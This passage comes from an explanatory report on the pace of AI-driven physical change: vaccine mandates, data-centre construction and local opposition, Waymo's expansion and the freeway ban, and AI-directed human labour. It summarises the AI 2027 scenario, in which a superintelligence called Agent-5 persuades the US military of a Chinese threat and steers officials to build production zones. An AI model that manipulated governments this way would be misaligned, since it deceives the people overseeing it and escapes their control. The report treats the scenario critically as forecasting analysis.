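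Pressure had larger effects in some countries. In the summer of 2021 France began to require proof of vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test in restaurants and on long-distance trains, and vaccination bookings rose to record levels as soon as the president announced the rule. In *The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake, health outcomes, and the economy* (2022), Oliu-Barton and colleagues estimated that such certificates had raised uptake by 13 percentage points in France, 10 in Italy and 6 in Germany by the end of 2021. These estimates depend on a model of how many people would have been vaccinated without the certificates.

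Governments need cooperation from courts, officials and voters even to make vaccination compulsory. Austria made it compulsory for adults in February 2022, suspended the law in March before issuing any fines, and repealed it that summer. In the United States, the Supreme Court blocked a rule that would have made large employers require vaccination or regular tests, but allowed a mandate for many health workers.

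Some AI systems are already very persuasive in experiments, and such a system might shorten this kind of delay by answering each person's worries individually, at any hour. But people would first have to listen to it, and many of those who refused the vaccine already distrusted whoever was recommending it.

### Trust since the pandemic

American trust in vaccine authorities has fallen since the emergency ended. In polls by KFF, a health research organisation, the share of adults who trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for reliable vaccine information fell from 63% in September 2023 to 50% in September 2025. The reasons differed by party. Many Republicans had lost confidence in the agency during the pandemic. Among Democrats, trust fell in 2025 as Robert F. Kennedy Jr, a longtime vaccine critic, took over the health department. In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17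 members of the committee that advises the CDC on who should receive vaccines.

Distrust seems to have spread to older vaccines. Measles vaccination among American children starting school fell from about 95% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5% in 2024–25, and the country had more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, the most since 1992. Missed appointments during the pandemic may explain some of the fall in vaccination, but a record share of children now have exemptions from school vaccine requirements.

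Distrust can also affect production. In May 2025 the health department cancelled a contract with Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine, and in August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Researchers could probably still design a vaccine within days of receiving a new virus's sequence, but companies would be less sure that the government would pay for factories before trials ended.

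## The data-centre build-out of 2025 and 2026

AI companies started building on a huge scale without a war or a pandemic to prompt them. The world invested $565 billion in data centres in 2025, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects the total to reach about $4 trillion by 2030. Both figures are from its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, which 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026) summarises in Chinese. Bank of America forecasts much higher spending, with $1 trillion in 2026 and $2.1 trillion in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026). Spending at that pace would pass the IEA's total about two years early, so the bank may be including spending that the IEA leaves out.

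### How fast capacity is growing

The IEA uses satellite images to follow construction at 93 large AI sites (Morales 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). Their projected capacity is about 50 gigawatts (GW), close to the United Kingdom's peak electricity demand. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Capacity grew tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. American aircraft output, measured by weight, grew only slightly faster in 1941 and 1942.

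The AI sites started from a small base, though. Data centres of every kind used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. They could use about 1,000 in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That is growth of only about 16% a year, at which rate electricity use doubles in nearly five years.

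In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) expect 33.8 GW of data-centre capacity to open in the top 20 US states in 2027, with about three quarters of it already under construction. They forecast 62.2 GW nationally for 2028, but builders have not started most of that. All three work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its data-centre forecasts.

### Memphis: running before the permit arrived

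One of the fastest large sites is Colossus, which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built in Memphis, Tennessee.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Early May 2024 | xAI starts work in an empty Electrolux appliance factory |
| June 2024 | The city's chamber of commerce announces the project |
| July 2024 | The first computers start training a model |
| August 2024 | The grid can supply about 50 megawatts (MW), and gas turbines on trailers provide more |
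| Early September 2024 | Musk announces that the 100,000-chip system is online |
| November 2024 | The Tennessee Valley Authority agrees to supply 150 MW |
| May 2025 | A new substation starts delivering the 150 MW |
| July 2025 | The county gives xAI an air-pollution permit for 15 turbines |

Musk said construction took 122 days. Nvidia, which supplied the chips, said training began 19 days after the first rack of computers arrived. Because xAI took over a factory, it didn't have to put up a building or ask the county to rezone farmland. But 100,000 chips and their cooling needed about 150 MW, three times what the grid could supply that August.

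xAI did not wait for the grid or for the permit. The full grid connection came eight months after the system went online, and the turbine permit came two months after that. County officials had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without a permit. By the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, had counted as many as 35 turbines on the site. People in the nearby neighbourhoods, which already had a lot of industrial pollution, got a public hearing only after the turbines had been running for months.

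xAI used the same approach for Colossus 2, which SemiAnalysis described as the first gigawatt data centre in the world. It bought a warehouse in Memphis and put turbines across the state line in Mississippi.

Building on bare ground takes longer. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe began building a campus for OpenAI in June 2024, and the first racks of Nvidia chips arrived a year later. The campus also got its own gas power plant.

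### Northern Virginia: four years and no zoning

The Digital Gateway, in Prince William County, Virginia, was supposed to be much larger than either, with up to 37 data centres on about 2,100 acres beside a Civil War battlefield. In 2021 landowners began asking the county to allow it, and in November 2022 the county changed its land-use plan. The chair of the county board, who supported the project, lost a primary to an opponent of it in June 2023. The outgoing board approved the rezoning that December after a 27-hour meeting. Residents sued, and in August 2025 a judge cancelled the rezoning because the county had not advertised the hearing properly.

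The developers, QTS and Compass, had plenty of money and knew how to build data centres, but they lacked a site where the law already allowed one. Northern Virginia has many such sites, where a company can build "by right", that is, without a vote if it follows the existing zoning rules. This route is closing too, as Prince William County moved in September 2026 to end by-right development of data centres, according to *Data Centers* (Urbano, 2026).

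An AI lawyer could have checked the public notice rules in seconds and perhaps saved the rezoning, although the residents who sued might have found another flaw. More intelligence would have helped less in Memphis, where xAI moved quickly mainly because it was willing to run turbines first and argue about the permit later.

### Waiting for a grid connection

Before connecting a data centre, a utility has to check whether its lines can carry the new load and then build whatever is missing. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the growing number of projects is straining planning and regulatory systems, which delays grid connections and other approvals.

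Many of the requests for grid connections are for data centres that nobody will build, because developers often apply in several places and use whichever connection comes first. In Ohio, the utility AEP had requests for about 30 GW. In July 2025 regulators made large new data centres commit to paying for at least 85% of the power they asked for, even if they used less. Requests then fell to about 13 GW. The rule gave applicants a reason to withdraw, so the utility didn't need a better way to study all 30 GW of applications.

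AI could do more to help with the existing grid, which has spare capacity except during the few hours a year when demand peaks. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated in 2025 that the American grid could take 76 GW of new load if the new users cut back for about 0.25% of the time, the equivalent of 22 full hours a year. That is more than SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2028. Software could decide which computing jobs to postpone, and batteries could cover some of the gap. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports an IEA estimate that data centres could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. But the Duke calculation leaves out local bottlenecks, and utilities would have to trust data centres to cut back when asked.

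In the meantime, some American developers are burning gas on site, as xAI did. The IEA estimates that on-site gas plants could supply 15 to 27 GW to data centres worldwide by 2030. Power from small plants usually costs more than power from the grid, and the plants pollute the neighbourhood. The agency also expects carbon dioxide emissions from data centres to rise by 70% by 2030 (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). On-site plants can also increase local opposition, so a developer who avoids the wait for a grid connection may have more trouble at the county hearing.

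### Electricians and travelling crews

The United States had about 819,000 electricians in 2024, with median pay of about $62,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau expected about 81,000 openings a year over the following decade, many of them to replace people who retire or change trades. An apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so someone who started one when xAI began work in Memphis would qualify in 2028 or 2029. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimated that the whole construction industry would need 349,000 additional workers in 2026. Its members would benefit from more training money and more visas, so the estimate may be too high.

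By the autumn of 2025, more than 6,000 people were building the campus in Abilene, a city of about 130,000, and many had come from elsewhere. Skillit, a hiring platform for construction workers, said in late 2025 that people who moved to data-centre work often earned 25% to 30% more than before. But higher pay mostly moves workers from one site to another. The Texans who made up half of TSMC's construction workforce in Arizona had left a state where Crusoe and many other data-centre builders were also hiring.

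Contractors reduce the need for skilled work on site by assembling electrical rooms in a factory and delivering them by truck. Factory workers can each learn one part of the job, as newcomers did on the wartime aircraft lines. AI could help by designing more of the building for factory assembly, and by scheduling crews so that electricians don't have to wait for plumbers to finish. Workers still have to connect the rooms on site, and in most places a licensed electrician must do or supervise that work.

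### Transformers, turbines and memory

Transformers change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel along power lines and then run equipment. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large transformer in the United States at 128 weeks in mid-2025, longer than the combined time it took to build Colossus and the first part of Abilene. Manufacturers wind much of the copper by hand and test each unit, so they can't expand production without training people.

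Orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose by 70% in 2025. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, make most of the world's large gas turbines. They have been cautious about adding factories, partly because American orders collapsed after a boom in the early 2000s.

Parts for the chips are also in short supply. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips and sits beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large quantities. TSMC packages the processor and memory together, which takes special production lines and some of the expertise used in its chip plants. By the start of 2026, AI companies were buying so much memory that makers of phones and laptops were paying far more for theirs.

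The delays caused by these shortages are easy to exaggerate. In the spring of 2026 many news outlets repeated a claim that half of that year's new American capacity would be late or cancelled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, trace this claim to a Bloomberg article about Chinese electrical parts, and argue that forecasters should go through the filings for each project. Developers had often ordered equipment early or found substitutes. xAI, for example, used trailer-mounted turbines, which were much smaller than those in a normal power station and available sooner.

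AI can help most when a sold-out component has a substitute. It could design a power system around smaller turbines and batteries, or make a model run on less memory, which would have the same effect as building more memory plants. When every substitute is also sold out, the developer has to wait for a new factory, which needs its own builders, machines and permits.

### Why neighbours object

In March 2026, 71% of American adults told Gallup that they opposed building AI data centres in their area, and 48% were strongly opposed. Opponents most often mentioned water and energy use, followed by quality of life, electricity bills and pollution, especially noise. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that Americans in ten states voted on 47 local measures about data centres on 3 November. They approved 33 of the 34 that would restrict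 data centres and rejected all 13 that would encourage them, which won an average of 20% of the vote.

Voters put local issues on the ballot partly because they are already angry about them, so the results probably exaggerate opposition nationwide. The Gallup poll doesn't have this problem, and it found nearly as much hostility.

The complaint that data centres raise electricity bills is the easiest to check. In PJM, the grid region that includes Virginia and Ohio, electricity suppliers pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. This payment rose from about $29 per megawatt-day in 2024–25 to about $270 in 2025–26, and the region's independent market monitor attributed more than half of the 2025–26 cost to data centres. Fortune (2026) cites studies projecting that data centres will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. Household bills would rise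 by a smaller percentage, because they also cover wires and other costs. If wholesale power were 40% of a bill, for example, the bill would rise by about 2% to 12%.

Some towns would accept a data centre on better terms. In November, voters in Perry, Ohio, required financial guarantees in return for tax breaks, and voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, reserved the right to approve any project above $450 million at a former factory site. A developer could satisfy Perry with a bank guarantee, but better engineering is a less reliable way to win approval. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* reports that local governments still reject plans with noise limits and closed-loop cooling, which reuses the same water. Iceotope sells cooling equipment, so it has no reason to play down what good cooling can achieve.

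### How much the opposition has stopped

Most of the organisations counting blocked projects also sell research about them. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, and charges for its full reports. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports a count from Heatmap Pro, a commercial intelligence service. Data Center Watch and Heatmap Pro both have an interest in the problem looking serious, while SemiAnalysis has customers who invest in the build-out. The Digital Infrastructure Governance & Society (DIGS) lab, which is affiliated with the University of Virginia, counts moratoria (temporary bans on new projects).

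| Compiled by | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | Projects cancelled after local opposition, 2025 | 25 (4.7 GW), up from 6 in 2024 |
| Data Center Watch | Projects blocked or delayed, January to March 2026 | 75, worth $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Projects blocked or delayed, April to June 2026 | 45, worth $68 billion |
| DIGS lab | Local moratoria in force, early November 2026 | More than 300, in 45 states |
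| SemiAnalysis | Projects that local moratoria are likely to delay, October 2026 | 3 (2.3 GW) |

The SemiAnalysis figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. SemiAnalysis checked each project in places with a moratorium, about 21 GW of capacity, and found that the ban usually didn't cover the site, didn't affect the permit or didn't change the timetable. The 2.3 GW is about 6% of the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2027. Many towns had also banned data centres when nobody was proposing to build one. Superior and Oshkosh in Wisconsin, for example, wanted time to write rules before a developer arrived.

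Data Center Watch's much larger numbers are consistent with this, because it counts delays as well as cancellations, and includes projects that residents stopped by other means, such as lawsuits or pressure on a council. A delayed project may still open, and a cancelled one may move to another county. But according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), the projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter made up more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch had started tracking in that period. Opposition is therefore probably a small problem for sites already under construction and a much larger one for those that still need approval.

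Opposition to data centres may be growing more slowly. Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, reports that the number of opposition groups doubled to 833 in early 2026 but had reached only 843 three months later. The DIGS lab found 73 new moratoria in June and 28 in September. But existing bans are becoming harder to remove. Local governments have extended at least 25 of them, and Woodford County, Kentucky, has made its ban permanent. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, reports that Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 after the midterm elections to keep its ban until the end of June 2027.

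Developers sometimes prevail despite local opposition. Fortune (2026) reports that people in Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later. The developer had sued the township for refusing the project, and the township settled.

### State and federal power

In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up environmental reviews and permits for data centres that add more than 100 MW of load. On 3 December 2026 he signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which streamlines federal permits for infrastructure. These measures help with power plants, but data centres usually don't need a federal permit, so states and local governments will still decide where most of them can go.

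States have begun to use that power themselves. New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on very large new data centres (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026). Maine had come within one House vote of being first, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that in August most other governors and legislatures were reluctant to copy New York.

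The more surprising case is Texas, which had welcomed data centres. In August, Governor Greg Abbott paused about 1,800 projects until applicants disclosed their tax breaks and their plans for power, water and cooling, according to TechSpot's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* (2026). On 21 September, he told the state's environmental regulator to suspend all permits related to data centres until the grid operator had audited its queue, according to Enerdata's *Texas (US) freezes data centre permits amid grid and resource concerns* (2026). However, Baddour's *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (2026) reports that two campaign groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott announced a pause.

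SemiAnalysis left Texas out of its reassuring count of delayed projects, and considers a long freeze there the biggest risk to the American build-out. An AI could audit the queue much faster than the grid operator's staff, but Abbott could either lift the freeze the day the audit finished or keep it for as long as it was popular. Many local moratoria expire between December 2026 and the summer of 2027, when developers will need to start building the data centres planned for 2028.

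## Driverless taxis and the delay between working technology and wide use

In October 2020 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began offering the public taxi rides with nobody at the wheel in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Six years later it makes more than half a million trips a week in 15 American cities, but most Americans still live outside the areas it serves. Better AI could remove some causes of this delay, but others depend on carmakers, depot workers, officials and the public.

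### From one suburb to 15 cities

| Date | Stage | Paid rides a week |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Driverless rides open to the public near Phoenix | – |
| August 2023 | California allows paid driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours | – |
| May 2024 | Service in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | Service has also opened in Austin | 250,000 |
| Early February 2026 | Service has just opened in Miami | Over 400,000 |
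| Late March 2026 | About 10 cities | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | 15 cities and 4,488 cars | Over 500,000 |

Waymo's rides grew tenfold between May 2024 and late March 2026, doubling about every six and a half months. The May 2024 figure comes from Oh (2026) and the later ones from the forecasting site FutureSearch. At that rate of growth, Waymo would have reached a million rides a week by mid-October. Americans make a few billion car trips a week. Assuming three billion, Waymo would be carrying all of them by early 2033. Each of its cars made about 130 trips a week in the first half of 2026, so it would need about 23 million cars, more than American factories make in two years.

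Growth has already slowed. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in February that the company would pass a million paid rides a week by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). Alphabet has not announced a higher figure since March, and in mid-November Waymo was still saying "over half a million". FutureSearch thinks Waymo actually provides between 550,000 and 700,000 paid rides a week.

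California has better records because companies must report their rides to the state's utilities commission. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier. At that rate, rides would take about 20 months to double. The September figure was only 8% above the previous peak in April.

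### Cars, maps and depots

Waymo isn't short of money. It raised $16 billion in February, as Waymo (2026) announced, and borrowed another $5 billion in September.

Waymo depends on other companies for its cars. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, reports that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October and wanted 8,000 by the end of the year, with Hyundai and the Chinese-owned brand Zeekr as suppliers. A month later it had 4,488, so it would have to expand its fleet by nearly 80% in six weeks to reach its target. The new Hyundai cars are only due to enter service in December.

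Waymo gave 3% fewer rides in California between July and September than in the previous three months, although its cars drove 18% more miles and almost half of their miles had no passenger. A shortage of cars therefore doesn't explain the drop. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars around to prepare for new areas.

Before opening in a city, Waymo maps the streets and tests its cars in stages. Claims Journal reports that this can take only a few months, but takes much longer where a city or state has no rules for driverless taxis. Extending an existing service is quicker. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Mapping is therefore probably a small part of the delay.

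Each city also needs depots where staff charge and clean the cars. Most services start small. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, a German blog post, repeats Bloomberg's September estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but just over 50 each in Houston and Orlando. Counting cities therefore overstates how widely people can use the service.

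### Work zones and the freeway ban

Some driving situations are so rare that engineers can test for years without seeing every version of them. Freeway roadworks have caused Waymo the most trouble in 2026. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, then stopped them in May after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled 3,871 cars to change their software and resumed freeway rides starting in late July.

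On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US 101 south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. In response, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, though it is still testing there with specialists at the wheel (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed freeway lanes and reports that the company has no final fix.

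A more capable AI might have understood the cones and the police cars, so the delay is partly technological. Once Waymo has a fix, though, it will still have to convince the DMV. The first attempt took more than two months and was inadequate, so officials have good reason to ask for stronger evidence this time.

### Permission and acceptance

California requires permits from both the DMV and the utilities commission. In August, the commission approved Waymo's expansion to a total of 18 counties, and the area covered by the company's reports more than tripled. Waymo can now open gradually in those counties, but it can't legally open in states that require a human driver. In January 2026, New York's governor proposed allowing driverless taxis outside New York City, but she dropped the proposal in February because the legislature wouldn't support it.

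Passengers and other road users have different reasons to accept or reject driverless taxis. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people had signed up before Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. But in a 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA, only 13% of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle, and about six in ten were afraid to ride in one. A nervous passenger can order an ordinary taxi, but a road worker can't choose which cars come past and has to rely on officials to keep dangerous ones away.

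### The people who support each car

When a Waymo car's software can't determine how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote worker, who might check the cameras and indicate which lane is open. The software still does the driving. In California, the cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times between July and September, about four times per 100 rides or once every 200 miles. Based on Bloomberg's fleet estimates, each car stopped slightly less than once a day. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so empty cars add to the staff's work too.

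In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any one time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Covering one post around the clock takes four or five employees, so Waymo probably employed about 300 assistants, or one for every ten cars. That figure excludes cleaners, mechanics and the crews who collect stranded cars. In Atlanta, Waymo has also paid delivery couriers to close doors that passengers left open. Timothy B. Lee's argument about odd jobs applies here, because someone has to be near the car to close its door.

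Waymo has not published how many people do this work in total. Its former rival Cruise had about 1.5 workers per car in 2023, according to The New York Times. An ordinary taxi that ran day and night would need three or four drivers, so even Cruise was replacing some human labour.

Average staffing can understate how many remote workers a driverless taxi service needs, because many cars may need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software could treat a junction without working lights as a four-way stop, but in many cases it first sent a remote worker a request to confirm this. The requests piled up, cars blocked the streets, and Waymo suspended the service.

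### How Cruise lost its permit

On the same day in August 2023, Waymo and Cruise, which General Motors controlled, won the right to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. Cruise lost its driverless permits less than three months later.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath the car. She survived with serious injuries. The human driver fled.

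Cruise staff met officials the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and had not mentioned the dragging, which the DMV learned about from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, reported in January 2024 that employees knew about the dragging but had wanted officials to see it in the video rather than hear about it from them, and that internet problems had disrupted the video in some meetings. The firm didn't find that employees had set out to deceive officials. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

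The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless rides nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. Cruise also changed its software so that a car would stay still after a similar crash, but its public driverless service never resumed. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The next month General Motors stopped funding the service, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited the cost and growing competition, so the lost permits weren't the only cause, but they had kept Cruise's driverless service off the road for over a year while Waymo expanded.

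Officials can't watch every trip or check every line of software, so they depend on what a company tells them. Cruise's engineers could correct the car's behaviour after a crash with a software update, but that didn't make the company's next report any more trustworthy. Waymo kept its right to drive on city streets in November 2026, and the DMV's stated complaint was about the cars' driving rather than the company's honesty.

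### What the safety records can settle

Waymo says its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The comparison is the company's own, but its reports to California are consistent with it. Its collision rate there, which includes minor contact, fell to 6.0 per million miles between July and September, the lowest in seven quarters.

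The figures are less informative about deaths. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so average human drivers would be involved in only about three deaths over 270 million miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so older miles may be weak evidence about the current version.

Waymo's good overall safety record is compatible with the DMV's ban. Most of the miles in that record were on city streets, and an official can't tell from a low average crash rate whether a car will stop for people repairing a freeway. Reimer thinks being somewhat safer than human drivers won't be enough anyway, because the public expects robots to be far better.

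Chinese operators publish less data that outsiders can check. Baidu's Apollo Go reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, a level Waymo had reached six months earlier. Baidu says its cars travel about 10 million kilometres for each crash that sets off an airbag, but that figure is hard to judge without a comparison with human drivers on the same roads. In August 2025 an Apollo Go car fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger inside, and in March 2026 a system failure left about a hundred of the cars stationary in traffic in Wuhan.

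Chinese city governments have often encouraged driverless taxi services, although taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned against them in 2024. Yet Apollo Go was no bigger than Waymo. This is some evidence that American regulation isn't the main reason driverless taxis are still rare, but it is weak because China and the United States also differ in fares, traffic and the cost of hiring a driver.

### The case that people and organisations set the pace

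Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI in general to spread slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products, people's decisions to adopt them, and diffusion through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic effects to take decades because the speed of each stage is limited. They cite electricity as one precedent. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work, which took about 40 years.

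Rapid progress in AI models wouldn't refute this argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who came round to their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed of human and organisational change, more than AI's abilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society.

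They also criticize people who want to keep existing institutions as they are. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. They think researchers should look for ways to remove a bottleneck once they have identified it. If clinical trials delay new medicines, researchers should ask how to make trials faster. For driverless taxis, researchers might ask how the DMV could test a fix for work zones within days without accepting weaker evidence.

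The Algorithmic Bridge (2025) makes a similar case against *AI 2027*, predicting that the bottleneck will move from intelligence to factors such as politics, old working habits and paperwork.

### What the taxi record can test

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that general AI tools have spread faster than computers did. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, almost 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. Personal computers took longer to reach even half that share. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that most people used it only lightly, for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. The record of driverless taxis can't settle this disagreement, because a chatbot runs on a phone or computer its user already owns and doesn't need a depot in every city.

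Another reply is that a sufficiently capable AI worker could join a company much as a new employee does, by reading its documents, attending its meetings and asking colleagues questions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies may find such a "drop-in remote worker" easier to use than earlier, weaker AI, which would require them to reorganise their work.

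Driverless taxis provide a partial test, since a Waymo car is already something like a drop-in driver. It uses ordinary roads, follows ordinary signs and picks up passengers through an app. When a person drives into a work zone, only that driver might lose their licence, but the DMV banned all of Waymo's cars because they share the same software. An employer with a thousand copies of an AI worker would have the same reason to stop all of them after one serious mistake. It could also correct them all at once, which it can't do with a thousand people.

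The comparison is weaker for office work, where a company can usually give AI a task without government permission. This also supports a third reply, from Ajeya Cotra, that AI companies can automate their own lightly regulated work first. Waymo's experience is a poor guide to how fast they could do that, but it is more relevant to power stations and other facilities that can injure people outside the company.

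People also disagree about when the technology started "working". Someone who expects a fast takeoff could argue that in 2020 Waymo's cars could handle wide, sunny suburban streets but not most of the country, and that they still can't reliably recognise a freeway closure. On this view, much of the six-year wait was for better AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor can't count that part as slow diffusion. This is probably true of many of the early years. The slower growth in 2026 is harder to attribute to one cause, because Waymo was waiting for new cars, correcting its software and dealing with regulators at the same time.

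Better AI might also reduce the need for new vehicles. Waymo's cars carry expensive sensors, but Tesla has sold millions of cars with cameras that it hopes will be enough for the cars to drive without a human. If Tesla is right, a good enough AI driver could reach many of them through a software update. Ukraine's drone makers similarly built quickly by using parts that already existed. State governments would still decide whether owners could let the cars drive themselves.

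## AI systems that direct human workers

Until robots are good enough, an AI that needed factories would have to get people to build them. AI-directed human labour means people doing physical work on an AI's moment-to-moment instructions, for example through an earpiece or a phone. Workers would no longer need to know the trade, which is part of the appeal. An AI could tell a former accountant who had never seen a switchboard which cable to pick up, where to put it and how far to tighten the bolt.

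### The special economic zones in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems direct human workers on a large scale. By mid-2028, a superintelligence called Agent-5 advises most senior American officials, and people are losing their jobs to AI. Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is developing terrifying new weapons, while the leading Chinese AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. To arm faster, both governments set up special economic zones where an AI plans production and many of the usual rules do not apply.

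Investors put trillions of dollars into the zones. Displaced workers move there for very high salaries and shares in the new companies. Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. It explains every detail of building a factory because its designs are generations ahead of anything the builders have seen. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month.

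Such zones would remove some of the permit delays that TSMC faced in Arizona. Outside the zones, institutions remain slow even in this story. The FDA approves new medicines faster than ever before, but still "excruciatingly" slowly.

Politicians also have to pass the laws that create the zones. In the story, 60% of Americans disapprove of the leading AI company in mid-2027. A year later, people are happy for AI to replace them because AI advisers manage the change well and politicians are generous to those who lose their jobs. That is a very quick reversal, and in 2026 the pressure on American politicians has mostly been to restrict AI companies' building projects, even in Texas.

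*AI 2027* attributes the political influence of its AI system, Agent-5, to ordinary lobbying rather than irresistible persuasion. Agent-5 gives officials better and faster advice than any human lobbyist could. It tells them which senators might be open to a deal and supports a case for trusting AI that many of them already believed. The forecasters think their scenario would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

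This makes the scenario harder to dismiss, but Agent-5 still depends on the same conditions as other lobbyists, such as a government that is already worried. Without the arms race, it might meet an official like Jesse Jones, who delayed the American rubber programme because he doubted the emergency. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the scenario unrealistically smooth. It argues that a surprise such as firm regulation could slow events down more than any surprise could speed them up. It also argues that the scenario overstates the importance of humanoid robots, because billions of human-shaped workers can already follow instructions.

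### Forethought's tenfold estimate

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, treats AI-directed labour as the first stage of an industrial explosion because it requires better AI but not better machines. Workers would carry phones or other sensors that recorded what they did, and an AI would use the recordings to advise each of them as they worked. It could also find ways to improve whole factories and coordinate large numbers of people on one complicated project. Forethought estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold.

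| Source of the gain | Estimated factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
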